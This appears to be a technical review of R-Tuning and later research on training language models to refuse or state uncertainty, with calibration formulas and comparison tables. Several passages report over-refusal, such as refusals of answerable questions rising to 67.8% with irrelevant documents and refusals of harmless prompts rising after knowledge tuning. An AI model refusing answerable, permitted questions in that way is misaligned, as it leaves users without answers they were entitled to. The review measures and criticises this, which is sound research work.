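A new task often changes the context given with a question as well as the question itself. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with the replacement form of R-Tuning, without giving it any documents, then tested it with and without retrieved documents. They measured over-refusal as a share of the questions the model could answer without help.

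With no documents, R-Tuning raised over-refusal from zero to 10.5%. With ten irrelevant documents, it raised over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8%. The tuned model refused twice as many questions as the untuned one, but its refusals were hardly more accurate: 52% were for questions it should have refused, compared with 50.5% for the untuned model. When one of the ten documents was relevant, over-refusal after R-Tuning was only 6.6%.

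When all the documents in the prompt were irrelevant, R-Tuning still raised the share of responses that were either correct answers or proper refusals from 29% to 46%. But a version that Zhou and colleagues trained with irrelevant documents in the prompt reached 62%, with over-refusal of 27%. The difference suggests that refusal depends partly on the setting in which it is trained. The evidence comes from one model and simple factual questions, so it shows that R-Tuning is sensitive to irrelevant text but doesn't show how it would perform on other tasks.

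Refusal can also depend on the wording of the instructions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know". When the instruction was removed from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The training method was different, but R-Tuning's main version also relies on a fixed cue, the query that follows each answer. Zhang and colleagues used the same wording in training and testing, so their results don't show how much refusal depends on that wording.

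### Do different refusals share a mechanism?

If refusal is a general skill, different kinds of refusal should have something in common inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by comparing refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals of harmful or improper requests. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one question about something fictional or unverifiable, one similar but improper request, such as for a real person's private details, and two harmless versions that the model should answer. They studied three models, each before and after tuning for both kinds of refusal.

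For each kind of refusal, the "refusal direction" is the model's internal state on a refused prompt minus its state on the matching harmless one, averaged over the pairs. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, so the two kinds of refusal share much of the model's internal processing. The directions separated mainly in the last layers, where one became associated with words about uncertainty and the other with words about law and privacy.

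A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

This supports the idea that refusal has a component that does not depend on the reason for refusing, but it is only distant support for R-Tuning's claim. Son and colleagues used CRaFT rather than R-Tuning for the knowledge tuning, and they kept only prompts that all six models already refused or answered as intended. Their knowledge questions were mostly about things that do not exist, not real facts that a model lacks. A shared direction could also reflect a general readiness to refuse, with no better sense of what the model knows. Their checks on the tuned models give some reason to suspect this. After knowledge tuning alone, refusals of harmless prompts that resemble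 harmful ones rose from 26% to 60% in Llama-3-8B and from 35% to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B, although they fell from 83% to 69% in Gemma-2-9B.

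## Whether learning uncertainty improves calibration

A language model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its confidence indicates. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

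ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where N is the number of answers, Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them and gets three right, a gap of 0.3. It is 50% confident in the other five and gets two right, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.2.

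A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. For this reason, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) pairs ECE with a measure of how well confidence ranks answers.

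Average precision (AP), the main measure in the R-Tuning paper, has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on the order of the answers. If the model in the example halved every confidence, 90% would become 45% and 50% would become 25%. The order and the AP would stay the same, while the ECE would fall to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that R-Tuning is "more well-calibrated" because its AP rose with model size, while the AP of vanilla fine-tuning sometimes fell. That conclusion doesn't follow from AP, so it depends on a separate ECE experiment in the paper's appendix.

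### Learned uncertainty against repeated sampling

The experiment used R-Tuning-U, the variant trained to say "sure" or "unsure" based on how much the untuned model's ten answers to each training question disagree. At test time, its confidence score combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure", as in the main version. The paper does not give the weights, so it is unclear how much the probability of "sure" contributes to the score.

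The baseline, Vanilla-C, has the vanilla fine-tuned model answer each test question ten times. If the model answers "Bulgaria" seven times and "Romania" three times, its final answer is "Bulgaria" with 70% confidence.

Sampling on the test question itself ought to have the advantage, but R-Tuning-U had the lower ECE in all 12 comparisons. Each cell gives its ECE first and Vanilla-C's second:

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
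|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, tuned subjects | 0.018 / 0.255 | 0.057 / 0.250 | 0.064 / 0.228 |
| ParaRel, held-out subjects | 0.054 / 0.291 | 0.132 / 0.271 | 0.124 / 0.258 |
| MMLU, tuned subjects | 0.212 / 0.246 | 0.092 / 0.243 | 0.120 / 0.239 |
| MMLU, held-out subjects | 0.172 / 0.258 | 0.093 / 0.209 | 0.078 / 0.200 |

R-Tuning-U also had the higher AP in all 12, by 0.35 to 16.35 points. It needs no repeated sampling after training, so it also takes less compute to run.

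The tuned models were still overconfident. With R-Tuning-U, LLaMA-13B was right on 48.4% of the questions from held-out ParaRel subjects, with an average confidence of 61.3%. Vanilla-C was just as confident (61.2%) but right only 40.8% of the time, so R-Tuning-U's smaller calibration error there came from better answers, not lower confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises. Higher accuracy does not explain the whole result, though. For OpenLLaMA-3B on the same questions, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other on accuracy, while average confidence was 43.9% with R-Tuning-U and 61.6% with Vanilla-C. The appendix gives complete figures for 11 of the 12 comparisons, and in seven of them lower confidence did more than higher accuracy to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

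A bigger weakness is the choice of baseline. Developers can often correct poor calibration after training by fitting a simple curve from a model's confidence to its accuracy on a separate set of questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that this reduced the ECE of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. Agreement among samples is a different signal, but the same correction, which Zhang and colleagues did not try, could have removed much of Vanilla-C's disadvantage in ECE. It would have done little for Vanilla-C's AP, because rescaling does not change the order of the answers. R-Tuning-U's advantage in AP is therefore harder to dismiss than its advantage in ECE, although AP does not measure calibration.

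Another experiment in the paper raises doubts about the learned "sure". Zhang and colleagues took Vanilla-C's answers and ranked them by R-Tuning-U's confidence in "sure". In 10 of 12 cases this gave a lower AP than ranking them by Vanilla-C's own agreement. For LLaMA-7B on held-out MMLU subjects, AP fell from 62.79 to 42.64. Since 42.66% of those answers were correct, a random order would have done about as well. Either the learned confidence does not work on another model's answers, or R-Tuning-U's good ranking depends more on the probability of the answer than on the learned expression of certainty.

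### The main version and its two labels

Zhang and colleagues report ECE only for R-Tuning-U. Evidence on the main version comes from *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with R-Tuning (Shizhe Diao, Xingyao Wang and Yangyi Chen). Xu, Wu and colleagues compared several ways of getting confidence from Mistral-7B, with HotpotQA as the training set. Their version of ECE is the average distance between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), calculated without bins. A perfectly calibrated model that was 70% confident in every answer would score 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), so their figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

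On this measure, R-Tuning did better than repeated sampling on three datasets (TruthfulQA, FEVER and HaluEval) and worse on three (HotpotQA, StrategyQA and ParaRel). Its worst result was 0.68 on ParaRel, where it answered only 14% of questions correctly and sampling answered 66% correctly. Xu and colleagues also found that R-Tuning's average confidence was 82% on answerable questions and 76% on unanswerable ones, a difference of only 6 points. Sampling's averages were 36% and 23%. In the original paper, R-Tuning-U consistently did better than sampling, but the main version of R-Tuning did not do so in these tests.

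Later papers often start from a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledged, the restriction to two labels. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes the two labels as effective for coarse uncertainty but unable to capture finer differences. SaySelf trains the model to state a confidence c, with the reward

R = 1 − 2(y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when c = p, so a model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. SaySelf had a lower error than R-Tuning on all six datasets. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a logarithmic reward for the same purpose. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) stays closer to R-Tuning-U. It samples a model's answers, calibrates the resulting probabilities, and only then trains the model to state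 them. R-Tuning-U skips the calibration step.

The broader idea, that a model can learn in training what sampling would reveal at test time, has held up better. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict how much a language model's sampled answers would vary in meaning. On TriviaQA and MMLU, these predictions were competitive with sampling at detecting hallucinations. This supports learned uncertainty as a substitute for sampling that requires less computation, which is a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues made.

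### Model size and the proposed mechanism

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that refusal is "an emergent ability", a term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They base this on comparing the probability of "sure" that R-Tuning-U assigns to its own answers with the probability it assigns to Vanilla-C's. They say the difference becomes more salient as models grow. The averages in their appendix differ by less than two points in every case. On MMLU the difference was largest for the largest model, but on ParaRel it was largest for LLaMA-7B.

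The calibration results do not show emergence either. On the tuned ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning-U's advantage in expected calibration error shrank as model size increased, from 0.237 to 0.193 to 0.164. It also shrank on the held-out ParaRel subjects, but grew from 0.086 to 0.122 on the held-out MMLU subjects. After R-Tuning, the smallest model already refused 87% to 96% of the unanswerable questions, so the ability was already present at that size. Three model sizes would be too few to establish emergence even if the trend were consistent.

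Zhang and colleagues explain the better calibration and accuracy by changes in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. To predict "sure" or "unsure" at the end of a text, the model has to adjust these states during training. They suggest that the adjustments add information about confidence to the states, which then helps the model answer easier questions.

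Zhang and colleagues present the ECE, accuracy and "sure" probabilities as a check on this hypothesis, but all three measure the model's output, so they don't show what happened to the hidden states or whether a change there caused the better answers. A useful control would have been to tune a model on the same answers with the "sure" and "unsure" labels shuffled. If accuracy had risen just as much, the information in the labels could not have been the reason.

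*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence, then examined its hidden states. The states had become more clearly ordered from low to high confidence, and reasoning accuracy had not fallen. This makes it more plausible that confidence training reorganises hidden states, as the first half of the hypothesis holds, but whether that reorganisation produces better answers remains untested for R-Tuning.

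### Filtering answers at the same answer rate

A developer who needs confidence only to decide which answers to withhold doesn't have to train the model to express it. In selective answering, the model answers every question, and a separate confidence estimator discards the answers that score below a threshold. The developer can change the answer rate by moving the threshold, without retraining.

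A fair comparison between this approach and refusal training requires equal answer rates, because almost any method makes fewer errors if it answers fewer questions. Junwei Zhang, Wang and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained R-Tuning's main version separately on each of three datasets, counted "unsure" as a refusal, and recorded how many questions it answered. They then set the threshold for selective answering so that both methods answered the same number.

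They filtered two kinds of model. One was the original model before any further training, with semantic entropy as the estimator, which takes ten extra answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. The other was a model that they had first trained with reinforcement learning to answer accurately, with no reward for refusing. There the estimator was a probe trained to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is correct. They call training for accuracy and filtering afterwards TAPS. The error rates below are percentages of the questions answered:

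| Model and dataset | Answer rate (%) | R-Tuning | Original model, filtered | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 32.5 | 41.1 | 34.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 15.2 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 48.6 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 47.2 | 46.3 | 39.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 25.2 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 60.2 | 18.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
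| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 57.2 | 42.9 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 24.7 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 73.9 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average | 42.7 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |

TAPS had an average error rate 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. About half of that reduction required no accuracy training, since the same probe on the original model lowered the average to 24.8%. The semantic-entropy filter beat R-Tuning in all nine settings. That result goes against the surprising 2023 finding that uncertainty learned in training works better than sampling on the test question. However, the newer study used a better sampling method than Vanilla-C and measured which answers each method accepted rather than ECE, so it does not refute R-Tuning-U's calibration figures.

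To explain such differences, Junwei Zhang and colleagues split the error rate r at answer rate c into parts:

r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. Answering ability, A, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, D, is the share of refused questions that the original model would have answered incorrectly.

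Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the trained model refuses 40, including 30 of those 50. D is 30/40 = 0.75, and 20 errors remain among the 60 questions it answers. If training also corrected five of these answers and made two others wrong, A is 3/60 = 0.05 and 17 errors remain, an error rate of 28%.

They applied this split only to TruthRL, the method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. TruthRL averaged fewer errors than the filtered original model at the same answer rates, 26.9% against 31.3%. Its distinguishing ability was no better, at 84.3% compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. The advantage came from answering ability, whose contribution averaged 5.1 points and was positive in all nine settings.

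The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for R-Tuning too. The finding about TruthRL does not apply, because R-Tuning did worse than the filter at the same answer rate. Filtering leaves the answers unchanged, so its A is zero. R-Tuning must therefore have chosen its refusals less well, turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, or both. The study does not report which.

Two features of the set-up may have put R-Tuning at a disadvantage. Its training texts consisted of the reference answer and the statement of certainty, whereas the filtered models reasoned before answering. Junwei Zhang and colleagues also treat every refusal-trained model as having a fixed answer rate. That is true of a model that says "I don't know", but R-Tuning's main version always gives an answer and a confidence, so an operator could also adjust its answer rate by setting a confidence threshold.

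### A learned filter on a new dataset

In a second study from October 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues asked whether it is better to train the answering model or a separate judge of its answers. They did not test R-Tuning, but cited it as a precedent for using a trained uncertainty model to score another model's answers. Their scoring rule has a threshold τ, which they tested at 0.65 and 0.85. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and a refusal scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds τ.

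As a baseline, they asked Qwen3-14B whether its own answer was true and rescaled the resulting confidence using 500 separate TriviaQA questions. Rescaling cut the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.314 to 0.189 without changing the ranking of the answers. They then trained a selector, a small set of added weights, on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were correct. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. Four versions of reinforcement learning on the answering model produced no consistent gains, although the training runs were small.

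The selector was less successful on Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training. It ranked answers better than the baseline, but its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than refusing every question. At the 0.65 threshold, it should have accepted only answers with more than a 65% chance of being right, but about 54% of the answers it accepted were right. Automatic grading by exact match explains part of the shortfall, since a partial human review found correct answers marked as wrong. With those grades corrected, the average score was still slightly below zero.
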